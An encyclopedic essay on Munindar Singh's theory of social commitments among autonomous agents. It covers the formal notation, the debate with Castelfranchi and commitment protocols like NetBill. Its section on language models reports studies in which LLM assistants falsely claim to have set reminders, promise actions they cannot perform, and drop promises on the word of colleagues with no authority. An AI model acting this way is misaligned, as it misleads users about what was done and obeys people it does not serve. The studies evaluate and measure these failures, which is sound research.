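# Munindar P. Singh's theory of social commitments among autonomous agents

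## What a social commitment is and why Singh made it public

A social commitment is a public relation between two agents in which one, the debtor, owes it to the other, the creditor, to ensure that some condition holds. An agent here is any program, person or organisation that acts and communicates on its own behalf or for someone it represents. Munindar P. Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, introduced the idea to research on multiagent systems in 1991 and has since developed it with colleagues. This branch of computer science studies how agents interact. Singh's theory is aimed mainly at open systems, where different parties build and run the agents and nobody controls or can inspect all of them.

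Suppose two software agents from different firms arrange a purchase, one acting for a seller, Bianca, and the other for a buyer, Alessia. Bianca's agent offers a camera at a price and Alessia's agent pays, but the camera never arrives. (The names and the camera come from Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an essay in honour of the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi.) To show that Bianca broke her promise, Alessia needs facts that Bianca, or someone judging between them, would also have to accept. She can't rely on Bianca's intentions, because she has no access to the other firm's program, and a program of a different design may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention.

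### Intentions, mutual beliefs and what is wrong with them

Artificial intelligence already had a notion of commitment, but it concerned one agent at a time. In the planning research of the 1970s, a commitment was an agent's attachment to a belief or a course of action, and a good planner made as few as it could to keep its options open. When work on multiagent systems began in earnest in the 1980s, researchers needed a notion of commitment that held between agents. They reduced it to a combination of intentions and mutual beliefs, concepts they already had. Two agents mutually believe a proposition when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and Nunes gave such an account in 1990, in which the members of a team cannot drop a joint commitment until they mutually believe that it no longer applies.

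Singh's first objection, which Alessia has just run into, is that the agents in most applications are autonomous and built differently, and their beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined" (*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*). A definition based on them gives verdicts that nobody can check and that can also be wrong. Bianca may have made her offer only to keep Alessia from taking somebody else's, and Alessia may have seen through it, so that neither believes the camera will come. Alessia could still file a complaint, but she would have no grounds for one if the commitment were just the mutual belief.

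The other objection is that agents cannot always reach mutual belief by exchanging messages. Suppose Bianca sends the offer over a channel with no limit on delay. She does not know that it has arrived until she receives Alessia's acknowledgement, and Alessia does not know that Bianca knows until she receives a further acknowledgement. Each message establishes one more level of belief but leaves the next one open, so no finite exchange produces mutual belief. Singh relies on a result by the computer scientists Chandy and Misra that under asynchronous communication, the only mutual beliefs in a system are those that held from the start. On Singh's account, AI researchers missed the difficulty because they had live human conversation in mind, and because they wrote their programs on the assumption that one message was enough, as if every assertion went into a central store that all the agents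 shared.

A defender could require only two or three levels of mutual belief, or adopt a rule that one delivered message suffices. Singh anticipates the rule and replies, rightly it seems, that it already stipulates when a commitment exists, so one may as well model the commitment directly. Stopping at two or three levels would escape the impossibility result, but Alessia would still have to find out what Bianca's program believes. The problem of inspection is therefore the stronger objection, since it would remain even if every message arrived immediately.

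In *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Singh (1991) distinguished two notions that had both been called commitment. A psychological commitment is internal to an agent, while a social commitment is external and runs from one agent to another. Singh argued that the two are related but should not be conflated. Part of the inspiration came from organisations. A paramedic nurse who gives a collapsed patient the prescribed dose of nitrates has acted correctly even if the patient dies, because the standard is the organisation's procedure, which is external to the nurse.

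### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor and y is the creditor, though the debt need not be financial. G is the context, the group within which the commitment arises, and p is the discharge condition, which is what x owes y.

The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the merchant is the creditor and the customer appears only in p. A constable's commitment to a district attorney to serve a subpoena on a citizen has the same structure, though few would say the citizen benefits. Singh prefers to leave judgements about who benefits out of the definition.

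The context is also an agent. The debtor and creditor are normally among its members, and it supplies the norms that apply between them. Singh calls it the "court of appeals" for their disputes. If Bianca sells through eBay, eBay is the context and can penalise her for failing to ship.

The condition p is a condition in the world, not an action or a state of anyone's mind, although it may refer to one. Committing to make the sky green therefore has a different test of success from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Others cannot always check an objective condition. In an example Singh gives elsewhere, a merchant of cello strings commits to supplying the oldest string in stock, and no customer will ever know whether the merchant did. A commitment gives a usable test of behaviour only when somebody besides the debtor can observe its conditions. Singh calls commitments public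 only in the sense that they exist between agents rather than within either one, so a commitment that two agents keep confidential is still public.

Most business commitments are conditional, and Singh's later work includes the condition in the notation, as C(x, y, r, u). This means that debtor x is committed to creditor y that if the antecedent r holds, the consequent u will hold. Here u replaces the earlier p, and an unconditional commitment has "true" as its antecedent. The notation no longer includes the context, though the theory still does. The rest of the discussion uses this notation.

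Bianca's offer creates C(Bianca, Alessia, pay, camera). Bianca does not yet owe the camera, but Alessia can make her owe it by paying. When Alessia pays, the commitment is detached and becomes C(Bianca, Alessia, true, camera), which means Bianca owes the camera unconditionally. When the camera arrives, the commitment is discharged. If Alessia has paid and the camera does not arrive, Bianca has violated the commitment. Bianca may also send the camera before Alessia pays, which discharges the commitment early. If Alessia never pays, Bianca does not violate the commitment, whether or not she sends the camera.

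Alessia's case consists of the offer, the payment and the missing camera, and doesn't depend on Bianca's state of mind. The basic formula has no deadline, and the camera may still arrive, so Alessia can show a violation only if the consequent includes a time limit or the parties have agreed when the interaction ends.

### What a commitment is not

An agent can commit to something without adopting it as a goal, although cooperative agents usually do adopt it. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to each of the 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to come. If 20 stay away, everyone who turns up gets a seat. If fewer do, the airline compensates the passengers it leaves behind and still profits from overbooking on average. The airline isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since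 it may firmly believe that no more than 100 will turn up.

The airline example shows a commitment without a matching goal only if compensation counts as the consequence of a violation. The ticket could instead be read as a commitment to board each passenger or pay compensation, which the airline could have as its goal. Bianca's insincere offer avoids this complication, because she owes Alessia a camera on payment but has no goal of supplying one. Agents also have many goals that they never commit to anyone.

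Commitments are harder to distinguish from obligations. Singh grants that an active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation, which an agent owes to a particular other agent, but he lists four differences. The parties can manipulate a commitment, for instance by delegating it to a new debtor or releasing the old one. A commitment includes its context. It lacks the moral connotation of an obligation. It traces back to something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation.

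The last of these is hard to reconcile with the 1999 paper, in which Singh set out to cover a family of norms with the concept of commitment. There, agents acquire some commitments by belonging to a group. A taboo, for example, is an implicit commitment that every member has to the group and that no member can cancel, and it binds members even if they have said nothing. Either the later essay narrows the concept or membership has to count as a kind of communication. The second reading would stretch the meaning of communication in a caste society, which Singh mentions as a case where agents get their roles automatically. The trading examples do not raise this problem, because everyone in them enters by sending a message.

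Singh also distinguishes commitments by what the debtor must do. In a practical commitment, the debtor commits to bringing something about, such as the delivery of a camera. In a dialectical commitment, the debtor commits to standing by a claim, as people do in an argument. The claim may concern the past, present or future, and the debtor need not believe it. A price quote can be either kind, depending on the convention in the trade. In the stock market, a broker's quote to a trader reports the last known price, so the broker commits to a claim about a fact. A shop's quote to a customer is ordinarily an offer to sell at that price.

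### What the 2008 logic added

The 1999 paper set out the parts of a commitment and constraints on how they relate, but expressly left a formal semantics, an exact account of when a statement about commitments is true, to later research. Several researchers, including Singh, then built reasoning systems on the notion, using rules that each looked sensible alone. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008), Singh supplied the semantics and used it to check the rules against each other.

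The model is a line of moments. At each moment, for each debtor x, creditor y and antecedent r, a function lists the consequents to which x would be committed if r held. C(x, y, r, u) is true at a moment exactly when u is on that list. For dialectical commitments, the list contains propositions, which the model represents as sets of moments. For practical commitments, it contains sets of periods that end with u becoming true, which represent the ways of bringing u about.

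A list may look like a crude device beside the usual semantics for logics of this kind, which asks whether u holds in every one of some set of possible worlds. But the usual device brings in unwanted inferences. Whatever is trivially true holds in every possible world, so every agent would be committed to every triviality. Singh's first axiom rules that out. With → for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", it reads:

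u → ¬C(x, y, r, u)

Once the consequent holds, the commitment to it is no longer active. This is discharge. It does not matter who made u true, or whether r ever held. The second axiom covers detachment:

C(x, y, r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(x, y, s, u)

If the antecedent has two parts and one of them becomes true, the commitment is then conditional only on the other. In Singh's example, a pharmacy commits to delivering medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering if the customer pays. When the whole antecedent is true, the same axiom makes the commitment unconditional, as it did when Alessia paid.

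Such precision helps show what is wrong with a rule that Singh rejects. In some earlier systems, including one by Singh and Amit Chopra, a commitment also disappeared as soon as its antecedent held, because the unconditional commitment was thought to have replaced it. Under the second axiom, when Alessia pays, detachment yields C(Bianca, Alessia, true, camera). The antecedent of this new commitment is "true", which always holds, so the rejected rule would remove it too, and Bianca would owe nothing just when she should owe the camera. The rule is harmless as a bookkeeping shortcut, but as a law about commitments it would eliminate every unconditional one.

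Singh considers eleven postulates and matches each to a constraint on the models. Any selection of postulates is sound and complete with respect to the models that meet the matching constraints, which means that what can be proved from them is exactly what is true in those models. A designer can therefore choose postulates to suit an application.

Read strictly, "pays and shows a prescription" means doing both at the same moment, so the pharmacy inference can fail for practical commitments. The inference is safe if the conditions stay true once they become true, as "the customer has paid" does, and people in business tend to think of conditions this way anyway. The logic also leaves out the context, the operations on commitments and explicit deadlines. It takes the function that lists the consequents as given, so it can show what follows from Bianca's having a commitment but not how she came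 to have one, which depends on the conventions about messages.

### The dispute with Castelfranchi

Singh and Castelfranchi, an early ally, both hold that social relations do not reduce to mental attitudes, but Castelfranchi gives minds a larger part in the relation. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), Castelfranchi calls the delegation and adoption of goals "the basic ingredients of social commitment". Roughly, one agent counts on another to achieve something, and the other takes that goal on. For Castelfranchi, social goals in the members' minds are what really hold joint activity together. In the same paper, Castelfranchi also criticises the idea of a group as a shared mind and calls for objective social structures alongside the mental ones, and so does not defend the mutual-belief approach in its old form.

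In 1999, Singh argued against Castelfranchi's 1995 account of social commitment. As Singh reports it, the account requires that the creditor have the committed condition as a goal, that debtor and creditor mutually know this, and that the creditor commit to accepting the commitment. Singh asks where such a series of commitments would end, and he gives a counterexample to the requirements as a whole. A professor who mails a student an offer of a research assistantship is committed as soon as the letter is mailed. The student may decline or may claim the post within the allotted time, and mutual belief may arise much later or never. If the letter gets lost, the professor avoids being held to the offer only because nobody knows about it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove that the commitment held.

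The essay for Castelfranchi adds what is probably the better argument. Between an offer and its acceptance the debtor is already on the line, because the other party can bind the debtor by accepting. If a commitment begins only with acceptance, the theory has no name for this interval, and once somebody works out a name for it, Singh expects it to look much like a one-sided commitment. Where acceptance does matter, the one-sided notation can express it. Suppose Bianca wants Alessia's word before she ships:

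C(Bianca, Alessia, C(Alessia, Bianca, camera, pay), camera)

That is, Bianca will send the camera if Alessia commits to paying on receipt. A designer can then add acceptance when a case calls for it, and the 2008 paper likewise calls Castelfranchi's requirement reasonable in some applications but not in others.

The philosopher Miranda del Corral disputes one-sided creation in *Social Commitments* (2010), arguing that without the other party's agreement an agent may feel committed inwardly but has no social obligation. Castelfranchi's later work requires less for agreement. In *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* (2009), he, Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues hold that one party's consent can be enough, that an unconditional promise already creates an agreement, and that silence can in some contexts confirm what others expect. They are discussing agreements rather than commitments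 as such, but their view is much closer to Singh's than Castelfranchi's 1995 position was. They still hold that to consent is always to consent to the fulfilment of someone else's desire.

Singh reports Castelfranchi's objection that if a debtor can create a commitment alone, an agent can threaten another by committing to harm it. If the creditor had to accept, the victim would refuse and the commitment would not form. Singh replies that a malicious agent can do the harm anyway. The victim has other remedies, such as making a counter-threat, ignoring the commitment, or treating it as a misunderstanding and releasing the debtor. Some legitimate commitments are also unwelcome to their creditors. For example, the president of an association may commit to all its members to punish the treasurer for embezzling. A member who later becomes treasurer is then the creditor of a commitment to punish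 him if he embezzles.

This argument shows that acceptance protects nobody from harm, but it does less to show that a threat is a commitment. Suppose Bianca announces that she will smash Alessia's window unless Alessia buys the camera by Friday. Friday passes, Alessia has not bought it, and Bianca decides not to smash the window. On the one-sided definition, Bianca's commitment is detached and she has violated it, whereas she would have complied by smashing the window. Alessia can remove the violation by releasing her, but if Alessia just ignores the threat, as Singh also suggests, the perverse verdict stands. Singh's treasurer example does not help much, because the member in it accepted the president's commitment at a meeting, along with everybody else, which is roughly what Castelfranchi requires.

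Singh has a better defence in the essay's passing qualification that a declaration creates a commitment given the appropriate circumstances and conventions. A marketplace could adopt the convention that announcements of harm create no commitments, and nobody would then have to accept or refuse anything. Del Corral similarly suggests that a threat is a social commitment only if the parties acknowledge it as a social obligation. Under this defence, however, the debtor's declaration is no longer sufficient by itself, and whoever writes the conventions has to decide which announcements create commitments.

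Singh is more convincing when he argues that beliefs and goals are not part of a commitment. In his example, a friend promises him a ride to the airport and does not appear. The friend is trustworthy and meant the promise, so he must have forgotten or had an emergency. He has still violated his commitment, and anyone can tell because he did not come. Whether the violation was excusable, as it may have been, can be settled afterwards. If the commitment consisted partly of the friend's beliefs and intentions, an onlooker would have to establish those before identifying the violation.

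The example doesn't explain how the friend's words came to be a promise. For that, both people must already understand such words in the same way, which again requires something like shared belief. The 1999 paper describes a group's implicit commitments, its habits of interaction, as common knowledge in the system. It adds that this is the only kind of common knowledge a real system can have, because it exists without messages having to create it. Singh's theory therefore does need common ground between agents. They must share the conventions that determine what an offer means before they exchange any messages, and two firms that build their agents separately need some source for those conventions.

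## How commitments are created, transferred, released and cancelled

Agents that share conventions about what messages mean can change their commitments to each other by sending messages. In 1999 Singh listed six operations on commitments and who may perform them. Yolum and Singh (2002) turned the list into formal rules in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* and changed who may perform some of the operations. In the table, x is the debtor, y is the creditor and z is an agent from the same context that was not yet a party to the commitment.

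| Operation | Who performs it (1999) | Who performs it (2002) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor, often by taking on a role | the debtor | C(x, y, r, u) |
| Discharge | nobody named; it happens when u comes about | the debtor | nothing |
| Cancel | the debtor, within the group's policies | the debtor | whatever the policies require (1999); a compensating commitment (2002) |
| Release | the creditor or the context | the creditor | nothing |
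| Delegate | the new debtor or the context | the old debtor | C(z, y, r, u) |
| Assign | the creditor, if authorised, or the context | the creditor | C(x, z, r, u) |

Suppose Bianca, a camera dealer, owes Alessia a camera that Alessia has paid for. Bianca discharges the commitment by delivering the camera, and cancels it by announcing that she won't. Alessia can release her by telling her not to bother, in which case Bianca has neither kept nor broken her word. If another dealer takes over the commitment, that dealer becomes the debtor and Bianca owes nothing. Alessia can also assign the commitment to her brother, which makes him the creditor. He can then release Bianca himself, which he couldn't do if Alessia had only asked Bianca to ship him the camera.

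Agents can perform five of the six operations just by saying so, given the right circumstances. They cannot discharge a commitment this way unless what they owe is itself a message. For example, Bianca cannot discharge her commitment to deliver a camera by declaring it delivered.

### Who has to agree to a delegation

In the 1999 version, either the dealer takes on Bianca's commitment itself or the context transfers it to the dealer. In the 2002 version, Bianca transfers it herself, in a single action that ends her commitment and creates the dealer's. In Yolum and Singh's example, a customer who has received goods sends the payment order to a bank instead of the merchant, which makes the bank responsible for paying the merchant.

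Taken literally, the 2002 rule lets Bianca make the dealer a debtor to a stranger without the dealer saying anything. This is hard to reconcile with Singh's view, in the essay for Castelfranchi, that an agent becomes a debtor through its own communications. He does allow this to happen indirectly, when another agent's message takes effect together with something the debtor said earlier. The bank probably fits that description, since banks agree in advance to honour their customers' payment orders. The 2002 rule is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the new debtor has agreed beforehand, but it does not include that agreement as a condition.

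The 1999 version protects the new debtor's autonomy but does little for the creditor, Alessia, whose consent neither version requires. A penniless friend of Bianca's could take over the debt and leave Alessia with a claim on somebody who will never pay. To prevent this, the context would need a policy against such transfers, and the 1999 paper permits policies on every operation. Delegation also complicates disputes. Kafalı and Torroni (2018) point out in *Comodo* that working out who is accountable for a broken contract is slow and costly for people, especially when the parties have delegated their responsibilities.

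None of the 2002 operations involves the context. This keeps the rules simple for two parties trading normally, but it removes the one agent that could release Bianca or transfer her debt when she and Alessia disagree.

### Metacommitments, norms and powers

Cancellation needs the most regulation. In an early version of the theory, every commitment had a clause stating when the debtor could cancel it. The clause could be "false", which made the commitment irrevocable, or "true", which let the debtor cancel at will. Most useful clauses fell between these extremes, such as one requiring the debtor to cancel some other commitment first. In the 1999 paper, Singh moved these conditions into policies, which can apply to any operation and are often commitments themselves.

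A metacommitment is a commitment about other commitments. For example, Bianca might commit to eBay that if she cancels a paid order, she will commit to refunding the buyer. In *Multiagent Systems for Workflow*, Singh and Huhns (1999) state the general rule that an agent may cancel a commitment provided it then satisfies the metacommitments that apply to the cancellation. Yolum and Singh add in *Commitment Machines* that such constraints are almost always present.

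Singh and Huhns wanted commitments that parties could revise without leaving the customer unprotected. In their example, one vendor sells valves and another sells hoses. Neither gives refunds, so a customer who buys valves and then finds no hoses to fit them is stuck with the valves. The vendors form a joint enterprise, which commits to refunding the price if it cannot supply matching valves and hoses, and to looking for an alternative order that would meet the customer's needs. After a customer has ordered, the manufacturer discontinues the valve and recommends a substitute that fits hoses of a different diameter. The joint enterprise changes both the valves and the hoses in the order at no extra charge. In a database, by contrast, nothing can revoke a value once a transaction has committed it, and changing the value takes a separate transaction with no record of the first.

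In Singh's theory, a sphere of commitment is a group together with its roles and the commitments that come with each role. An agent that wants to be a seller must have the capabilities the role requires and accept the role's commitments. In return, it gets the authority to act as a seller. Most of a role's commitments are metacommitments, such as a seller's commitment to fulfil any order it accepts.

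In Singh's account, metacommitments create a society and are its norms, and the members' actions then produce everyday commitments under those norms. A rule that an agent follows without owing it to anyone is not a norm. For example, an agent may have a policy of committing to help whenever somebody asks. The policy is a norm if the agent fills a role that requires helpfulness, because it then owes the policy to the group. If the agent owes it to nobody, the policy is only a habit, though each promise the agent makes is still binding.

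To show how far this reaches, Singh rewrote several legal and ethical concepts as commitments, among them those of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who sorted legal relations into a few basic kinds in the 1910s. The context matters here, so the formulas use the 1999 notation, C(debtor, creditor, context, condition), with G as the society or the relevant part of it. A claim is what one agent can demand of another:

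Claim(x, y, p) = C(y, x, G, p)

Alessia's claim to the camera is simply Bianca's commitment seen from the other side. A power is an agent's ability to force a change in another agent's legal relations, and its definition needs a metacommitment:

Power(x, y, r) = C(G, x, G, request(x, G, r) ⇒ perform(G, r))

Here r is an operation on some commitment in which y is debtor or creditor. The formula means that the group is committed to x to perform r whenever x requests it. For example, if eBay has committed to Alessia to impose a refund on Bianca when Alessia asks, Alessia has a power over Bianca.

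Singh's definition of a claim is straightforward, but his definition of a power is more doubtful. Alessia can release Bianca from a debt just by telling her so, without making any request to the group. This is surely an ability to change Bianca's legal relations, yet on Singh's definition Alessia has a power of release only if eBay has also committed to releasing Bianca at Alessia's request. He chose the definition to reflect his assumption that ultimate power rests with the group. It suits a marketplace that settles disputes, but his own release operation doesn't qualify as a power under it.

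### Can a debtor cancel and still have been bound?

If Bianca may cancel her commitment to Alessia whenever she likes, it is not obvious that she was ever bound. In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Molina (2023) argues that a person can take on a moral obligation to somebody else while keeping the power to release themselves from it, and reports that the opposite view is widespread. Singh need not take a side, because his commitments carry no moral connotation. But the problem still matters in practice, since Alessia gains little from a commitment that Bianca can drop without penalty.

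Singh wrote in 1999 that arbitrary cancellation would subvert the purpose of commitments. In the essay for Castelfranchi he nevertheless holds that a debtor can cancel at will, and he relies on the context to penalize cancellation. He draws on Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's distinction between regulation, which controls behaviour through norms and penalties for breaking them, and regimentation, which makes bad behaviour impossible. Engineers who are used to building a whole system tend to want regimentation, but it requires control over every agent, which nobody has in an open system.

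Singh illustrates regulation with a merchant who commits to supplying goods and then cancels. The marketplace may accept the cancellation as legitimate if a tsunami has destroyed the factory and the merchant refunds the customer. If the merchant has instead found that the goods would now fetch a higher price, the marketplace may penalise the cancellation, perhaps by revoking the merchant's credentials or pursuing fraud charges in court. If the marketplace does not respond sensibly, Singh says, either its designers made a mistake or the customer was foolish to join it and rely on an untrustworthy merchant.

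Besides their reasons for cancelling, the merchants differ in that only the tsunami merchant is said to give a refund, which may partly explain why the second merchant seems to behave worse. The marketplace must also find out why the merchant cancelled. It can verify a tsunami, but a merchant who wants a higher price can invent a supply problem, and then the marketplace has to judge motives. The violation is still easy to observe, but deciding on a penalty can require the kind of evidence that Singh's definition of commitment was meant to avoid.

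His reply also makes the practical force of a commitment depend on the context. A merchant who can open a new account tomorrow loses little when eBay closes the old one. The commitment still gives eBay a reason to act against this merchant and not against one who never promised anything, but it gives Alessia no security.

Singh is less convincing when he treats a rule that the creditor must accept a cancellation as a form of regimentation. Under such a rule Bianca could still keep the camera, but announcing a cancellation would not end her commitment, so she would be violating it. Singh's own theory needs some rules of this kind. If Bianca could also cancel the metacommitment that requires a refund, Alessia would be no better off, so the chain has to end in commitments that the debtor cannot cancel. The 1999 paper includes such commitments. An "ought", for example, is a commitment to the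 group that the group can release but the debtor can never cancel. "At will" is therefore best read as a default that the context can change. The agent remains free to break the commitment and face the consequences, which is the important difference from regimentation.

### Language models as debtors

Two studies published in October 2026 by largely overlapping teams apply Singh's definition to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents can identify who may release them from a promise. It uses 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company chat channel, where one assistant serves a whole team. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later somebody calls the booking off. It may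 be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. An automated message then announces that the agenda is final, and the researchers record whether the assistant books the room.

Wei and colleagues say that Alice "cancels", but in Singh's terms she releases the assistant, because the assistant is the debtor. The colleague she names is a deputy with authority to release the assistant, not a new debtor. The operator's policy serves as Singh's context. When the researchers gave no policy, they left the manager's direct and hinted cancellations out of nearly all their scores because there was no single right answer. Singh's theory explains this ambiguity, since the context may release a debtor, but without a policy it is unclear whether the manager acts for the context.

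The six models made two opposite mistakes. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, still acted in 69% of runs after Alice herself had called the request off. It would acknowledge her message, then book the room a few turns later. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never did this, but it dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague with no authority directly told it to. The 83% is slightly inflated, because the model also failed to act in 17% of runs in which nobody had called anything off. One type of request left out text the assistant needed, and the model asked for it instead of acting.

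A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated gpt-6.1-sol's mistake but did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which still acted in 75% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise, whom they owed it to and any change in its status. When Alice or her deputy had released a promise, Qwen3.5-9B had still acted on it 67% of the time, and the ledger alone cut that to 6%. But without the policy, the five models recorded unauthorised messages as releases in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding the ledger to the policy raised the strict accuracy of gpt-6-luna, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 83%. The strict measure also requires the assistant to tell Alice in certain cases, such as when it drops a promise on her deputy's word. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error.

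Singh's theory requires an agent to know which commitments are still active, which the ledger records, and who may change them, which the policy specifies. The scoring assumes the creditor has this authority, so the results cannot show that Singh's rule is the right one for offices. They show that these models often fail to follow it without help, at least in short scripted exchanges covering six kinds of task.

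Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied the point at which an agent makes a promise. A chatbot that says it will remind a user tomorrow may not run again until the user writes. The researchers gave 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar favours to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Without tools or information about their own runtime, the models promised something they could not do in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. Under Singh's rules, such a false claim does not discharge a commitment, because the agent still has not done the task.

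OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses under the same conditions, mostly because it told users that it could not do what they asked. It also judged the whole study, including its own answers. Human annotators found that the automatic checker flagged too many replies. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the failure rate for the four open models is at least 31.5%. Telling these models in plain sentences what their runtime could do lowered their failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler to call.

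Tang and colleagues add a feasibility condition to Singh's definition. They consider a promise about the future sound only if the agent has some way to carry out the action when the time comes, and they call a promise that fails this test an "empty commitment". On Singh's account, a promise binds the debtor even if the debtor cannot keep it, as with the overbooked airline. A postulate in Singh's 2008 logic rules out commitments to logical falsehoods, but a reminder that no program will send is still logically possible. Singh would therefore say that the user has a valid claim to the reminder and that the chatbot will violate its commitment.

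There are good reasons to keep feasibility out of the definition. If an impossible promise created no commitment, a debtor could escape by showing that it had never been able to perform, and the creditor would have to inspect the debtor's configuration to learn whether anyone owed her anything. The chatbot's operator can do this and can usefully test feasibility before the chatbot replies, but the user can only wait to see whether the reminder arrives. Singh and Huhns instead require an agent to have the capabilities for its role when it joins a sphere of commitment. A marketplace that applied their rule would not let a chatbot without a scheduler take on the role of sending reminders, but a chatbot that promised a reminder anyway would still owe it.

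## How commitment protocols work and how compliance is checked

Two firms that build their agents separately can get the conventions they need by adopting the same protocol, a specification of how the agents interact. A traditional protocol lists the sequences of messages that agents may send, often as a finite state machine, a diagram in which each arrow represents a message that moves the interaction from one state to another. A commitment protocol instead defines each message's meaning by the commitments it creates or changes. The agents may then send messages in any order, provided they meet the resulting commitments.

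Yolum and Singh illustrate the difference with NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents over the internet. In their simplified version, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts it, and the merchant delivers the encrypted goods. The customer sends an electronic payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt containing the key to the goods. A state machine with only these six steps excludes a merchant who advertises by sending an unrequested quote, a customer who trusts the merchant enough to accept without seeing a price, and a merchant who sends trial software to somebody who has agreed to nothing. All three make commercial sense, but a designer would have to think of each one in advance to add arrows for it.

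### What a message commits its sender to

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh worked out an alternative to defining protocols as state machines. An agent communication language is a standard set of message types, such as "inform", "request" and "promise". Singh objected that a state machine doesn't define what these messages mean, so a designer could replace every message with an arbitrary token and still have the same protocol.

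Singh adopted the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a speaker makes three claims with every message: that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. Singh turned each claim into a commitment. If Bianca's agent informs Alessia's agent that a camera is new, it commits to Alessia that the camera is new and that it believes this. It also commits to the group they trade in that it has reason to know. Alessia can check whether the camera is new by looking at it, but to check the agent's sincerity she would have to find out what it believes. Singh accepts that the sincerity commitment is unusable in open systems, so the practical value of his approach lies in the other two commitments.

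Singh's formal table makes the receiver of a request the debtor, so Alessia could apparently commit Bianca to providing a camera just by asking for one. In his commentary, however, Singh explains that the receiver normally has to accept the request, unless it has already committed to honouring such requests. This fits better with his view that agents become debtors through their own communications.

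Under this semantics, the state of an interaction consists of the commitments in force, regardless of the steps that produced them. Agents can therefore skip a step, or enter a protocol halfway through, if the right commitments already hold.

### NetBill in the event calculus

Yolum and Singh made such reasoning exact with the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. An event happens at a particular time. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "the customer has paid". Events initiate fluents, which then hold until an event terminates them. Yolum and Singh treat commitments as fluents, so messages can start and end them. Three rules restate discharge, early discharge and detachment as effects of events. The detachment rule changes C(x, y, r, u) to C(x, y, true, u) when an event makes r hold.

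A NetBill specification then needs only a meaning for each message. By sending a quote, the merchant (m) commits to delivering the goods if the customer (c) accepts, and to sending the receipt if the customer pays. By accepting, the customer commits to paying if the goods are delivered, written C(c, m, goods, pay). Delivering the goods makes "goods" true and also creates C(m, c, pay, receipt), so that this commitment exists even without a quote. The payment order and the receipt make "pay" and "receipt" true, respectively.

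Suppose the merchant starts by sending the goods, before any quote or acceptance. The interaction then goes as follows.

| Message | Facts that now hold | Commitments in force |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant sends goods | goods | C(m, c, pay, receipt) |
| Customer sends payment order | goods, pay | C(m, c, true, receipt) |
| Merchant sends receipt | goods, pay, receipt | none |

After the first message, the customer owes nothing and can ignore the goods. The merchant risks little, because the files are useless without the key. If the customer had accepted beforehand, the same delivery would have detached the acceptance, and the customer would owe the payment. Delivery has the same meaning in the protocol in both runs, but its consequences differ. The designer does not have to describe either run separately.

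The journal version, Yolum and Singh's *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2003), also examines a run in which the customer pays first. No commitment is in force yet, so the merchant owes neither the goods nor the key. If the merchant then sends the goods, it commits to sending the receipt, which contains the key, if the customer pays. But the detachment rule applies only when an event makes the antecedent true, and the customer paid before the commitment existed. The commitment therefore stays conditional, and a merchant who never sends the key violates no commitment.

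Yolum and Singh say this run may be unsafe for the customer, though she can still choose it if she trusts the merchant. The rule itself also looks defective. In Singh's 2008 logic, detachment depends on whether the antecedent is true, regardless of when it became true, so the merchant would owe the receipt as soon as it sent the goods. Even under that logic, the customer would have no claim between paying and receiving the goods.

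The approach accommodates changes better. To allow returns, the designer adds one message that makes "goods" false and releases the customer from paying. A customer who has accepted and received the goods can then send them back, and the interaction can stop there because neither side owes anything unconditionally.

### Planning a run and compiling a machine

An agent that can reason with these rules still has to decide what to send. Yolum and Singh gave an existing event calculus planner the rules, a starting state and a goal. The planner searches for a sequence of messages that would lead from that state to the goal. Starting with no facts or commitments, and aiming for goods, payment and receipt, it found three runs. One starts with a quote, one with the customer's acceptance and one with the goods. An agent can run the planner again whenever the other party does something unexpected.

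A plan includes the other party's messages, which the agent cannot control, so it shows only how the interaction could reach the goal. The planner also does not check which runs are safe. To exclude the run in which the customer pays first, Yolum and Singh added a precondition that a payment order counts as payment only after the goods have arrived.

Planning during an interaction takes computing power that simple agents may lack. The earlier paper on commitment machines offers a way to do the reasoning in advance. A commitment machine consists of states and their meanings, messages and their effects, and a list of the states in which the interaction may end. The machine for NetBill has eight states. In one, the merchant has delivered, the customer owes payment, and the merchant will owe a receipt once the customer pays. The designer doesn't specify the transitions between states, since they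 follow from the meanings.

A compiler can then work out the arrows and produce an ordinary finite state machine. It starts from the state in which nothing has happened. For each state and message, it adds the message's effect to what already holds and draws an arrow to the state that captures the most of the result. It leaves out arrows that would add no information.

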